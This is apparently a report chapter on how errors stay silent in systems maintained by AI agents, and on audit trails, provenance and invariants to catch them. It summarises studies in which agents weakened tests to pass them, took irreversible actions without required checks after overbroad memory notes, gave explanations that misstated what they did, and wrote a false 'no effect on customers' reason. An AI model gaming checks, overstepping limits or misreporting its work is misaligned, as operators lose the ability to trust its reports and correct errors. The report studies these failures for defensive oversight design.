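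Agents can also create a second record for something that already has one. *The Feature That Has Never Worked* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes Zabriskie, a concert app that Meiklejohn builds with AI agents. One agent added eight concerts at "St. Augustine Amphitheatre", although the database already had the venue as "The St. Augustine Amphitheatre". The app's duplicate check compared exact names, so it missed the duplicates. One duplicate had no start time, so it went live at the default of 7:00 p.m., half an hour before the real one was due. Users who had signed up for the real concert got no notification. Meiklejohn then found 288 duplicates that had built up over several weeks.

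An earlier job that only looked finished had affected the same feature. Meiklejohn had asked an agent to add map coordinates for every venue, but 204 of the 684 scheduled shows still had none. The program that started live coverage skipped any show without coordinates and gave no error message. He had the agent log 64 incidents in total, 13 of which involved a hidden failure.

Errors can also spread unnoticed when work passes through several agents. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related programming tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures. It traced how the omission of a security step at one stage carried over into later ones. A later agent works from what it receives, so it may have no way to detect the omission.

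### Agents that read their own output as fact

An agent with memory reads its stored notes before it acts and adds to them afterwards. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) writes this as two equations, which look like this without the terms for goals and rewards:

aₜ = π(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ))

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

At step t, the model π takes an action aₜ based on an input xₜ and what the reading function R retrieves from the memory Mₜ. The writing function U then updates the memory using the input, the action and its observed result oₜ. The next action depends on the updated memory, so one bad entry can affect many later steps.

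Bad entries are common enough to matter. In tests of memory files for accounting problems, *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (2026) found transactions that the model had omitted, duplicated or invented. One entry had the note "sandwich", which appeared nowhere in the conversation.

A note can also be wrong because it turns a single instruction into a general rule. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had users tell agents to stop asking for confirmation during minor coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. A grading model rated 93% of the 599 resulting notes as broader than the instruction. One note recorded that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

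The researchers then gave the agents simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a payment goes. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took an irreversible action without the necessary check in fewer than 1% of cases. With notes, it did so in 66% to 81%, depending on the type of task. The broadest notes did not consistently lead to the most unsafe behavior, so reading the notes would not reliably have predicted it.

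In another experiment by Liang and colleagues, agents correctly updated outdated software tests and kept notes on how they did it. Later, when the tests were right and the code was wrong, the notes led them to weaken the tests. On a benchmark whose tests can be passed only by violating the specification, the notes raised Claude Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, though they barely affected Claude Fable 5. In a self-maintaining system, one legitimate repair can therefore lead an agent to disable the check that would have caught a later error.

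Contrary evidence doesn't always remove a false belief. *Honest Lying* (2026) studied agents that write down why they failed a task and read the explanation before trying again. In 16 simulated household environments where the agents were stuck, none of their 121 explanations mentioned the object they were supposed to find. The agents could solve some of these environments with their memory switched off.

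Deleting a bad note may not be enough either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a process it calls error reproduction. An agent follows a wrong rule, the record of its work reflects that rule, and a later session derives the same rule from the record. If someone at the rental firm deleted a note stating that discounted customers pay €249.75, an agent that later studied six months of invoices would probably write it again.

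Wang and colleagues compared agents that stored the lessons they drew from past work with agents that used each lesson once and discarded it. Discarding did better in all four comparisons, by 3 to 28 percentage points, with the largest gain for Llama 4 Scout on household tasks. In most of the settings studied, rules derived from work done under a suspect rule were more likely to be suspect. This is only a correlation, and harder tasks could explain some of it, so the experiments do not establish how often one error leads to another in this way.

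In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran the loop for a long time, starting with stores in which nine out of ten records were false. At each step, a model read a random sample of the records and added its own answer to the store, and no records were ever deleted. Of 220 runs, 173 ended with mostly false records and 39 with mostly true ones. Only 8 ended in between, so an average across runs is a poor guide to what will happen to any one system.

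The models copied false records less often when they had learned the answer in training. When everything they retrieved about a real fact was false, they repeated the falsehood 41% of the time for the best-known facts and 71% of the time for the least-known. Models don't learn a rental customer's discount in training, so a firm's own records probably belong with the least-known facts.

Chen and colleagues also tried admitting only new records that agreed with the existing ones. This raised the share of false records to 99.3% for every model, because false records were already in the majority. The experiment used mostly invented facts, and the results changed considerably when the store ranked records by similarity instead of sampling them at random. But the reason the check failed is simple, and it would apply to any firm that tests new entries only against what its agents have already written.

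### Twenty-two silent incidents in one agent system

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives the most detailed account of silent errors in a live agent system. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a personal assistant that collects information, maintains a knowledge base and sends summaries to his phone. It had about 40 scheduled jobs, 4,286 unit tests (small automatic tests of individual pieces of code) and 827 further checks on its configuration and behavior. Between April 9 and June 2, 2026, he documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automatic indicator showed it as healthy.

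Research on large computer systems calls this situation differential observability, meaning that a system's users experience a failure that its monitoring doesn't detect. At the rental firm, 320 customers can see a wrong price on their invoices, while the monitoring shows that the programs run on time and the ledger balances.

Wu sorted the incidents by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Typical silence | Example |
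|---|---|---|---|
| Quirks of the computer or platform | 1 | Hours to weeks | A difference between versions of the command shell disabled a monitor's own alarm |
| Wrong assumptions in the design | 4 | Days | A program looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| Errors swallowed or stripped of their cause | 5 | Hours to days | An alert showed only "HTTP 502", although the original response named an exhausted quota |
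| Fabrication by a model | 4 | Hours to days | A summary announced a software release that had not happened |
| Skipped steps and blocked diagnostic tools | 8 | Up to 60 days | A finished job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

Fabrication is a class of error that older software doesn't have. In one case, a nightly job asked a model to extract interesting points from about 290 notes, then to find connections between them. A malformed character in one note cut a request short, and the server returned an error message. The job's logging function wrote that message to the same output as the results, so the program saved it as an interesting point. In the second step, the model received error messages and wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" (Hugging Face is an AI model repository). The assistant sent this to Wu as a routine digest.

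There was no such crisis. Wu calls this type of failure "fail-plausible" because the system turns an internal error into a believable statement. The most important fix was a single redirection operator that sent error messages to a separate output.

Wu reports that nearly every incident had a trigger that set it off, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that hid it. In the false analysis, the malformed character was the trigger and the logging function was the amplifier. Concealers in other incidents included a status file that always recorded success and a quiet-hours setting that suppressed an emergency alarm.

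The discount error fits the same pattern. The agent's tidying change was the trigger, the billing program that applied the new value to 320 invoices was the amplifier, and the lack of any comparison between invoices and contracts was the concealer. Restoring the percentage would fix only the trigger. Another agent could later make a similar change to the tax rate, and that error would spread and stay hidden in the same way. Wu reports that every recurrence in his system followed a repair that fixed only the trigger.

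The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. In the shortest case, the agent saved a note in a file whose name had a special meaning in the system. The model then answered every later message from Wu with a code that the system deleted before delivery, so he received nothing. In the longest, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied scheduled jobs access. It also denied the diagnostic tools access, so they returned empty results that looked normal. Wu concludes that how long a failure went unnoticed depended less on the code's complexity than on whether the fault lay between components, where no test ran.

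A person reading the system's output found roughly 70% of the failures, often because a summary looked thin or didn't arrive. Unit tests found almost none, partly because Wu chose incidents that had stayed silent, which excludes errors that a test caught. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive user. Someone who reads a few digests a day can notice a strange one, but nobody at the rental firm reads 4,000 invoices.

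Wu also reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether his checks could have prevented them. They would have fully caught none and given partial warning of two. In 12 of the 15 cases, the checks missed the problem because nobody had thought of that type of failure. The checks he added afterwards would at least partly block a repeat of 13. He tested new checks by deliberately breaking the system to see whether they fired. On this evidence, a growing collection of checks protects well against known errors, but an operator shouldn't assume that a long list of passing checks rules out new kinds of error.

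The study covers one system on one computer over eight weeks, so its percentages may not hold elsewhere. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, the Anthropic model that had helped build the system and also drafted the paper, and no independent person repeated the classification. The 22 incidents include only failures that someone found. Any that were still silent in June are missing, so the true range could extend well beyond 60 days.

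### A software catalog and a memory system

Two other accounts help show which of Wu's findings are specific to his system. *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (Yoshimi, Terasaki and Yamada, 2026) describes a program that rebuilds a public catalog of 68 software projects every day. The program gives each project a score out of 100, including 20 points for having a README, the file that introduces a project to new users. When a request for this file failed, for example because a server was overloaded, the program recorded that the project had no README and lowered its score, so the catalog would have presented a temporary network fault as a flaw in the project.

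The team found this when a second coding agent reviewed the first one's work with instructions to look for failures. They changed the program to count failed requests separately and to stop if more than 20% failed. A failed run also no longer replaces the last good version of the data. These changes interrupt the spread by keeping the program from turning missing answers into false data.

Yoshimi and colleagues had a worse loss in a related search tool, which covers 336 scientific applications. Two software packages each had two entries, so the tool collected their documentation twice. A cleaning rule treated any text that appeared under more than one entry as boilerplate and deleted every copy. For one package, the search index lost all 22 installation pages and kept 17 passages instead of 183.

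The team's benchmark did not reveal the loss, because it counted a question as answered if the tool retrieved any passage about the right package. The problem was discovered when a user asked how to install the software. As in most of Wu's incidents, a person who needed the output noticed what the tests had missed. The team did not compare the agents' work with conventional development, and a human programmer could have written the same cleaning rule, so the errors can't all be blamed on the use of agents.

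*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) reports a much better record for the memory system of a coding agent that has worked on one large project since January 2026. The system relies on hooks, small programs that run automatically at set points, such as the start of a session. Over two months, it logged 78,933 hook runs and 85 failures, none of them silent. All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks.

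Each hook writes a line to a log before it starts work. If a hook does not run, its line is missing, and a check at the start of the next session reports the gap. This check would have exposed the job in Wu's system that never ran. But Helwig states that a hook can crash before it writes the line, that the log itself can fail, and that a fault in the middle of a session goes unreported until the next one begins. The figures also come from a single project, and the people and agent who built the system reported them.

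More importantly, the log records whether the memory system ran, not whether the memories were true. If an agent saved a note that discounted customers pay €249.75, the log would show a successful run whether or not that was true. The software proposed 340 decisions and failed approaches for long-term storage, and 106 were kept after a review. The agent usually carried out this review, and a person checked it in batches. Helwig doesn't report how many of the other 234 were false and how many were merely unhelpful, but a system that saved everything automatically would have kept them all.

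## Recording every change so that it can be traced

If a clerk changes a customer's discount, a colleague can ask the clerk about it months later. That doesn't work with an agent, because each new session starts with only what is in its files. It will usually offer a plausible explanation of what an earlier session did, but it is guessing. An audit trail for agents therefore has to preserve the instructions the agent received and the material it read, as well as the change itself.

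### What each entry should contain

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes recording eight fields for every action an agent takes: the action the model proposed, the rules a program applied to it, any human approval, the command that ran, its effects, the information the agent used, the versions of the agent's code and tools, and the agent that delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly because that reasoning varies between models and partly because some providers may forbid customers to log it.

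A business record also needs the old value, since nobody can restore it otherwise. For one of the 320 contracts, the rental firm's entry for the discount change might look like this:

| Field | Entry | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| Change and task | Change 48,213, task 907 | Log service |
| Record | Contract 1187, discount field | Database |
| Old and new value | 10 → 0.10 | Database |
| Valid from | 1 January 2025 (unchanged) | Database |
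| Recorded at | 3 March 2026, 02:14 | Database |
| Agent | Records agent, session 5521 | Login service |
| Model | Provider's exact version identifier and settings | Model gateway |
| Instructions | "Tidy the contract database and store rates consistently", plus version 17 of the standing instructions | Model gateway |
| Inputs read | Schema, contract table, code of the contract program | Tool gateway |
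| Tool calls | One database command that changed 320 rows, one edit to the contract program | Tool gateway |
| Code versions | Contract program 212 → 213, billing program 88 (unchanged) | Code repository |
| Check results | All contract tests passed, no billing tests run | Test runner |
| Stated reason | "Rates are now fractions. No effect on customers." | Agent |

The most revealing line is the list of inputs, which shows that the agent read the contract program but never opened the billing program. That explains why the agent didn't update it. The check results show that no billing test ran after the change. With only the old and new values, an investigator would know that the field had changed but not why the agent missed half of the job.

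This one task produced 320 changed values, a new description of the field in the schema and a new version of the contract program. Someone who finds the entry for any of these changes can use the task number to find the others.

Some logging schemes leave out details needed to trace a change. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) examines a draft standard for agent identity from the IETF, which develops internet standards. The draft's seven minimum audit fields include the action an agent requested, but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient of an email. At the rental firm, such an entry would show that the agent had updated the discount field, but not that it had written 0.10.

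Separate fields also make the trail easier to search than a plain text log. In a test by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a text search for a particular rule check returned 79 matches, of which one was relevant, while a lookup by field returned only that entry. They planted the incidents in synthetic logs and chose the questions themselves, so the difference could be smaller in practice.

### Logs, snapshots and two kinds of date

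An append-only event log gains one entry for every change and never loses or overwrites any. A snapshot is a full copy of the data at one moment. A firm that has both can reconstruct its records at any time t:

records at t = last snapshot before t + all logged changes between then and t

If the rental firm kept only nightly snapshots, they would show a discount of 10 on one night and 0.10 on the next, but not which agent changed it or why. They would also miss a value that was wrong for three hours one afternoon, even if the billing program ran then. An event log records short-lived values like this, along with the agent and reason for each change, but a single change that bypasses the log makes every later reconstruction wrong. If the firm keeps both the log and the snapshots, a program can check for such changes each night by applying the day's logged changes to the previous snapshot and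 comparing the result with the new one. Any difference points to a change that the log missed or recorded wrongly.

A log that holds only the changes takes up little space. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, so the rental firm's 2,000 changes a month would take up roughly one megabyte. Agents take many steps for each change, and keeping copies of everything they read takes far more space. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) kept a separate log of what passed between coding agents and their models. In one set of runs, this log was 2.78 times the size of the agents' own records because two of the agents rewrote a whole file at every step and the researchers kept every version. It needed to be only 1.08 times their size.

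*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) mentions saving space and time by keeping full histories for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest. This works only if someone can tell in advance which actions are risky, and the discount change looked like housekeeping. The rental firm would be safer keeping full histories for any field that affects a price, a tax or a payment, however trivial the task appears.

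Each fact also needs two dates, one for when it became true and one for when the system recorded it. Suppose a customer signs an amendment on 10 June that grants a discount from 1 June. An invoice sent on 5 June matched the firm's records at the time but was wrong under the amended contract. If the database stores only one date for the discount, an agent checking the invoice in August can't tell whether the billing program made a mistake or the discount was recorded after the invoice was sent.

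In the entry for contract 1187, only the second date is new. The customer's terms had not changed since January 2025, so no invoice should have changed either. The drawback of keeping two dates is that every query has to specify which one to use, and an agent that picks the wrong one will get a plausible answer to a different question.

### Tracing a value back to its sources

To explain a computed value such as €249.75, an investigator needs its lineage as well as the audit trail. In *Why and Where*, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) called lineage "provenance" and distinguished two kinds. Why-provenance is the source data that influenced whether a result exists. Where-provenance is the place a program copied a value from.

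*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference between why-provenance and where-provenance with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists their tours. A query for the name and phone number of every agency that offers boat trips returns a list that includes HarborCruz. HarborCruz is on the list because of two rows, its entry in the agencies table and its Monterey boat trip in the tours table. Those rows are its why-provenance. The where-provenance of its phone number is a single cell in the agencies table, which is the place to look if the number is wrong. But if HarborCruz doesn't run boat trips, the error is in the tours table, which isn't part of the phone number's where-provenance.

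In the version of where-provenance that *Provenance Traces* (2008) describes, a value keeps its link to a source when a program copies it but loses the link when a program calculates something new. A clerk who starts with €249.75 in the ledger could follow the copy back to the invoice total, but no further, because the billing program calculated that amount. Why-provenance would also lead the clerk to the list price and the stored 0.10, but not to the version of the billing program that divided by 100.

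Lineage also depends on how the query is written. Cheney and colleagues show that two queries that always return the same results can still have different provenance. In the travel example, a query can take the agency's name from either table, because the two names must match. Agents often rewrite working code, so the firm should capture lineage when a program runs. Lineage worked out later from the current code may describe a route the value never took.

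The next choice is how detailed the links should be. Suppose the rental firm calculates each invoice from one contract and one row of the price list, and each invoice has ten fields.

| Level | Links recorded for 4,000 invoices | What a change to 320 discounts would flag |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 2 | All 4,000 invoices |
| Row | 8,000 | The 320 invoices for those contracts |
| Cell | At least 40,000 | The amounts on those 320 invoices |

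Table-level lineage is cheap but leaves a person or program to search through 3,680 correct invoices. Row-level lineage narrows the search to the right customers, although it also flags their invoices when an agent merely corrects a phone number in the contract. Cell-level lineage avoids these false alarms at the price of many more links. A reasonable compromise is to use it for amounts of money and the fields they depend on, and keep row-level links elsewhere. (These links also let a firm find everything that an error damaged.)

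Two open standards provide a common format for such links. *PROV-DM* (2013), from W3C, the main standards body for the web, has three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file or a value. An activity uses entities and generates new ones. An agent, which can be a person, an organization or software, is responsible for an activity and may act on behalf of another agent. In these terms, the discount of 10 and the discount of 0.10 are two entities, and the tidying task is the activity that used one and generated the other. The records agent carried out the task on behalf of the firm, following instructions, which PROV calls a plan.

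W3C warns that using one thing while making another doesn't prove that the second derives from the first. An agent, for example, may read forty files and rely on only two. Software can log which files the agent opened, but finding out which ones affected its decision is harder and usually requires running the task again without some of them.

In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extended PROV to prompts, model calls and tool runs. Once a programmer adds a short marker to each tool and a wrapper around the model, the software records inputs and outputs automatically. They demonstrated it on a metal 3D-printing project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, where an agent's decision about one layer affects its decision about the next. The evaluation was preliminary and did not measure how many errors the records helped people find.

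OpenLineage is designed for programs that process data on a schedule. Its *Object Model* describes jobs, each job's runs, and the datasets they read and write, where a dataset in a database is normally a whole table. Optional fields hold the code version, the database query, the data version and any test results. The format also records when a run was due separately from when it took place, which helps explain why a report due on Monday contains Tuesday's prices.

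This format can record false links if every input is treated as a source of every output. For a job that reads customers and orders and writes a summary of each, that produces four links, although only two are real. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet* can record the actual sources of each output, down to individual fields. The rental firm could use OpenLineage for its monthly billing run and PROV for its agents' sessions.

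Neither standard ensures that a record is true. The documentation for prov, a software library for working with PROV, describes the format as capturing "someone's account of what happened, not an absolute truth".

### How a hash chain protects the log

Agents at the rental firm can edit the database, so a trail stored there as an ordinary table would be open to editing too. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and for a good function such as SHA-256 nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, builds its log roughly as follows:

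1. Give the new entry the next sequence number, i.
2. Write its contents in a fixed format, so that the same contents always produce the same text.
3. Look up the hash of the previous entry, hᵢ₋₁. The first entry uses a fixed starting value.
4. Compute the new hash from all three: hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁, i, contents).
5. Store the entry together with hᵢ₋₁ and hᵢ.
6. Regularly copy the latest hash to storage that the log's administrators and the agents can't alter.

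To check the log, a program starts at the first entry, recomputes every hash and reports the first one that doesn't match. It also reports missing sequence numbers. Suppose an agent tries to hide the discount change by altering the old value in entry 48,213 from 10 to 0.10. The entry's contents no longer match its hash. If the agent replaces that hash as well, the new hash doesn't match the copy in entry 48,214. To make the entries match again, the agent would have to recompute every later hash, and the last one would still differ from the copy in outside storage.

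The outside copy is essential because the chain alone misses some tampering. Bindschaedler and colleagues tested edits and deletions at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone revealed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the last entry each time, because no later entry held its hash. The chain also can't reveal a forked log, in which someone keeps two versions that split at some point and shows them to different people, because each version is consistent in itself. Bindschaedler and colleagues detected every attack when they also published fingerprints of each batch of entries.

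They published these fingerprints on a blockchain, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. A blockchain makes sense when two companies may end up in a dispute and have no third party they both trust. For a firm's internal audits, Bindschaedler and colleagues think a hash chain with write-once storage is enough.

A permanent log can conflict with a customer's right to have personal data erased. *aiAuthZ* deals with this by encrypting the sensitive contents and computing each entry's hash from a fingerprint of those contents. An operator can then delete the contents without breaking the chain of hashes, and the log still shows that the event happened.

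All of this proves only that nobody has altered the log since the software wrote it. The entry for contract 1187 includes the agent's false statement that the change had "no effect on customers", and the chain will verify that entry for as long as the firm keeps it. In a more extreme test, Dai and colleagues added a hash chain to a coding agent's software and then made the software write false records. It left out the model's reply in 14 runs and inserted a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others, and the chain verified the records from all 28.

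### When the stated reason doesn't match the query

Agents usually explain their work, but the explanation can differ from what they did, so it is not a reliable record. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives an example. An analyst asks which region had the highest average revenue per active customer, excluding trial accounts. The agent names a region and says it excluded the trial accounts, but the query it ran includes them. A reader who sees only the answer and the explanation has no reason to doubt either.

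That example is hypothetical, but Dutta and Moharir also ran an experiment. They require the record of a computation to state the computation explicitly, run, refer to tables and fields that exist, carry out the operations the user asked for, give the same result when repeated on the same data, support the final answer, and be open to inspection. Their experiment directly scored four of these seven properties: whether the query ran, fit the schema, performed the right operations and supported the answer.

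Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev, a benchmark on querying databases. In one condition, the model wrote only a query. In another, it first described the intended operations in plain language. In the last, it first filled in a structured plan that listed the tables, filters and calculations. A program ran each query and compared its result with a reference query's result. The program then compared the structure of the two queries and failed the model's query if, for example, it was missing a filter or used a sum in place of an average.

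| Out of 100 questions | Query only | Description first | Structured plan first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query ran | 84 | 83 | 82 |
| Correct answer | 20 | 22 | 24 |
| Computation passed the checks | 39 | 43 | 40 |
| Answer matched the query and any description or plan | 84 | 67 | 82 |
| Correct answer, but the computation failed | 11 | 13 | 11 |

In the three conditions, 55.0%, 59.1% and 45.8% of the correct answers came from a computation that failed the checks. Each percentage is based on only 20 to 24 correct answers, and the 95% interval for the first runs from 31.5% to 76.9%, so they don't show which way of prompting is best. The percentages are probably also too high, because the checking program can reject a valid query for being written differently from the reference.

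A wrong query that gives the right answer is still a risk if the system runs it every month. If an agent at the rental firm writes a query to count active contracts but doesn't exclude cancelled ones, the total will be right until the first customer cancels.

The checks also let many wrong answers through. When the model wrote only a query, 39 computations passed, but just 9 of those had the correct answer. Ambiguous questions may account for some of the other 30, but a computation that passes such a check can still easily be wrong. Accuracy was low throughout because Dutta and Moharir used one small model in a deliberately simple setup, and better systems would score higher. The experiment is more useful for showing that the answer, the computation and the explanation can each be right or wrong independently of the others.

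The comparison between descriptions and queries matters most for an audit trail. When the model described its plan in plain language, 83 queries ran but only 67 answers passed the consistency check, whereas the two figures were equal in the other conditions. A reviewer who relied on the description would probably have misunderstood what the query did in about 16 cases. The rental firm should store each query exactly as the database ran it, with the version of the data it ran on, and treat the agent's description as a comment.

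### Why the agent shouldn't write its own trail

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on tracing agents, sorts recorded links by how they were made. Software may log a link as it happens, a person or a model may infer it later, or the agent may declare it. The survey ranks declared links as the weakest, because a model can cite a document it didn't use or act on a note it never mentions. The same caution applies to the model's written reasoning, which is text the model produced, not an observation of how it reached its decision.

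Moving the log from the model to the harness, the software that calls the model and runs its tools, helps but is not always enough. SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, accepts one tool call at a time. Dai and colleagues found that when a model sent several at once, the harness rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection left gaps in the records of 19 of 28 runs, but the records still looked complete. Across five harnesses, 33 of 365 unaltered records would have misled a reader, and nearly all of these came from SWE-agent. None of the 16 agent frameworks the researchers audited kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

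Careful reading doesn't make up for this. When the researchers altered records in one place, the best AI reader flagged 49% of the altered copies and 5% of the clean ones. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% and 10%.

A separate log worked much better. Dai and colleagues placed one program between the harness and the model to record every message, and used a second program to record each process that started and each file that changed. They then compared this log with the harness's own record to find events that the record left out and events that it invented. In a test with rules fixed in advance, the comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. It also exposed all 28 of the false records that the hash chain had verified.

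Both recording points proved necessary. In one experiment, the researchers made the harness change a failed test result to a pass before the model saw it, so the message log also showed a pass. The process log still held the test's real exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. That code exposed the false result in all 11 runs where a test had failed. These were coding tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not apply to months of bookkeeping.

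Zhao and colleagues give a more general argument for a second record. An agent that sends three emails and logs them all produces the same log as one that also sends a fourth without permission and leaves it out. Inspecting the log therefore cannot show that the agent followed the rules, even if the log is signed or hash-chained. A mail gateway that all email has to pass through would record the fourth message. Zhao and colleagues recommend that anyone making a claim about an agent, such as "every change is logged", say which records would settle it and who writes them.

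For this reason, separate services fill in almost every line of the rental firm's entry. When any agent's command changes a value, the database records the old value and the new one. A gateway in front of the model records the instructions and replies, and the test runner records its own results. Each night, a program can then compare the agent's report with the database's record. If the agent reports 320 changed rows and the database shows 323, three changes need an explanation.

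Agents in a self-maintaining system also edit software, so an agent that can't write to the log may still be able to change the program that does, perhaps while fixing a slow database. The rental firm would also have to keep the recording programs, their settings and their storage outside the part of the system that agents maintain, and let only a person change them.

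## Choosing rules that correct records must satisfy

A failed invariant can give the rental firm a reason to check its audit trail. But it is hard to choose invariants that a plausible wrong value will violate. Most rules that are easy to write would accept an invoice for €249.75.

### Six kinds of rule

Six kinds of invariant are useful for business records. They run roughly from weakest to strongest, and the strongest relies on an external anchor, which is evidence that the agents cannot write to. For an invoice that the billing program issued after the agent changed the discount field, they give these results:

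| Kind of rule | Example at the rental firm | Result for the €249.75 invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Type and range | A discount is a number from 0 to 100 | Passes, because 0.10 is in range |
| References between tables | Every invoice belongs to an existing contract | Passes |
| Conservation | A sale adds the same amount to revenue and to what customers owe | Passes, because both rise by €249.75 |
| Order in time | No invoice has an earlier date than its contract | Passes |
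| Agreement between two programs | The billing program deducts the discount that the contract program displays | Fails, 0.1% against 10% |
| Agreement with an external anchor | The invoice equals the list price less the discount in the signed contract | Fails, €249.75 against €225 |

A tighter range would have caught the error. If the firm required every discount above zero to be at least 1%, 0.10 would fail. But an agent that converts a field from percentages to fractions would probably convert the limit too, since it looks like part of the same job.

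Simple checks on single values also seem to catch few silent failures in large software systems. Lou, Jing and Huang (2022), in *Demystifying and Checking Silent Semantic Violations in Large Distributed Systems*, studied 109 silent failures in nine widely used systems, including databases and file systems. In 51% of the failures, the faulty function already had some of these checks. The researchers judged that adding proper ones could have detected only 9% of the failures.

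Under a conservation rule, a total can change only through recorded events. For example, the number of machines in the yard plus the number on hire must equal the number the firm owns. If an agent records a return without adding the machine back to the yard, the sum falls one short of the number owned.

Rules about time can cover changes as well as records. The firm could require every change to a price term to come after a signed amendment. The discount change would break this rule, because no customer had signed anything. Every harmless change of units would break it too, but these false alarms are acceptable because they get someone to look at such changes.

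Comparing two programs works only if they are independent. If both called the same function to read the discount, or if one agent wrote both from the same misreading, they would agree on the wrong amount. Having two ways to obtain the same fact is still valuable. Lou and colleagues describe a failure in the database HBase that users noticed because two commands for reading the same data returned different sizes.

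The firm also has to retest old records. In 40% of the failures in that study, the system obeyed the rule at first and broke it later. Maintenance work, such as an upgrade, triggered 23% of the failures, and agents in a self-maintaining system do maintenance all the time.

### Which errors each kind catches

A rule that catches one kind of error may be useless against another. At a firm like this one, the six kinds of rule should catch the following:

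| Kind of rule | Deletion | Duplication | Wrong amount | Wrong category | Changed unit | Invented record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type and range | No | No | If extreme | No | If values leave the range | No |
| References | If other records point to it | If the rule allows one invoice per contract and month | No | If the category doesn't exist | No | If it names no real contract |
| Conservation | If one side remains | If one side appears twice | If the two sides differ | Rarely | If only one side changes | If it has no counterpart |
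| Order in time | If it leaves a gap in a series | Rarely | No | No | No | If its dates conflict |
| Two programs | If they keep separate records | If they keep separate records | If one calculates correctly | If both assign categories | If one missed the change | If they keep separate records |
| External anchor | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the document shows the purpose | Yes | Yes |

Each "yes" in the last row assumes that the anchor covers the fact in question. Wrong categories are the hardest to catch. If an agent books a €900 repair as the purchase of a machine, the amount is right, the ledger balances and the bank statement shows a €900 payment. Only the supplier's invoice shows what the money was for.

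The first four kinds of rule work best against deletions and broken links. But in the document-editing tests, the strongest models' errors were mostly incorrect changes to content rather than deletions, so as models improve, errors may shift toward the columns where these rules are weakest.

The firm can partly make up for this by watching a few totals, though these aren't invariants because correct records can change them too. Total revenue is a poor choice, because the discount error raised it by only 0.8%. The total of all discounts granted would have been much better, because it fell from €8,000 a month to €80.

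### Books that balance and are still wrong

Accounting has unusually good internal rules, which makes it a useful test of what such rules can do. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 710 sets of documents from invented businesses. Each set contains opening balances and records such as invoices, contracts and bank statements, some of them irrelevant. The model must write the journal entries (the bookkeeping record of each transaction), cite the documents that support each entry and produce a balance sheet.

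In 480 of the sets, the documents agree with each other, and a program calculates the right answer. The other 230 contain a planted contradiction, which the model should report instead of producing a balance sheet. For the consistent sets, the researchers scored both the balance sheet that the model reported and one that a program recomputed from the model's own entries.

| Model | Reported balance sheet correct | Recomputed balance sheet correct | Entries written, as a share of those expected |
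|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 46.5% | 46.3% | 91% |
| Grok-4.3 | 31.0% | 35.0% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.5% | 54.8% | 94% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 6.7% | 47.3% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.9% | 29.2% | 53% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.3% | 30.2% | 94% |

DeepSeek's entries would often have produced the right balance sheet, but the model added them up wrongly. An internal rule that checks totals against entries would expose such errors. It would have found much less wrong with GPT-5's books, where the totals generally followed from the entries but more than half of the balance sheets were wrong.

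Grok wrote only 40% of the expected entries, but its totals mostly matched the entries it did write. If an agent leaves out a whole transaction, both its debit and its credit are missing, so the books still balance.

Current models would probably score higher, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and was run at a low reasoning setting. However, the documents were cleaner than real paperwork, which may have made the task easier. Newer models could still produce books that are consistent but wrong, because double-entry bookkeeping does not prevent this.

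Tumpati and colleagues also tested whether the internal check could help the models. A program showed each model where its balance sheet differed from its entries and let it revise the answer once. For the three models tested, the share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the models became worse at reporting contradictions between documents, with detection falling by 13 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 17 for Qwen and 52 for Claude Haiku 4.5. This part of the test had only 23 contradictory sets, and the fall for Gemini could be chance. The result is still a concern for operators, because the feedback probably pushed the models to make the figures agree when they should have reported that the documents disagreed.

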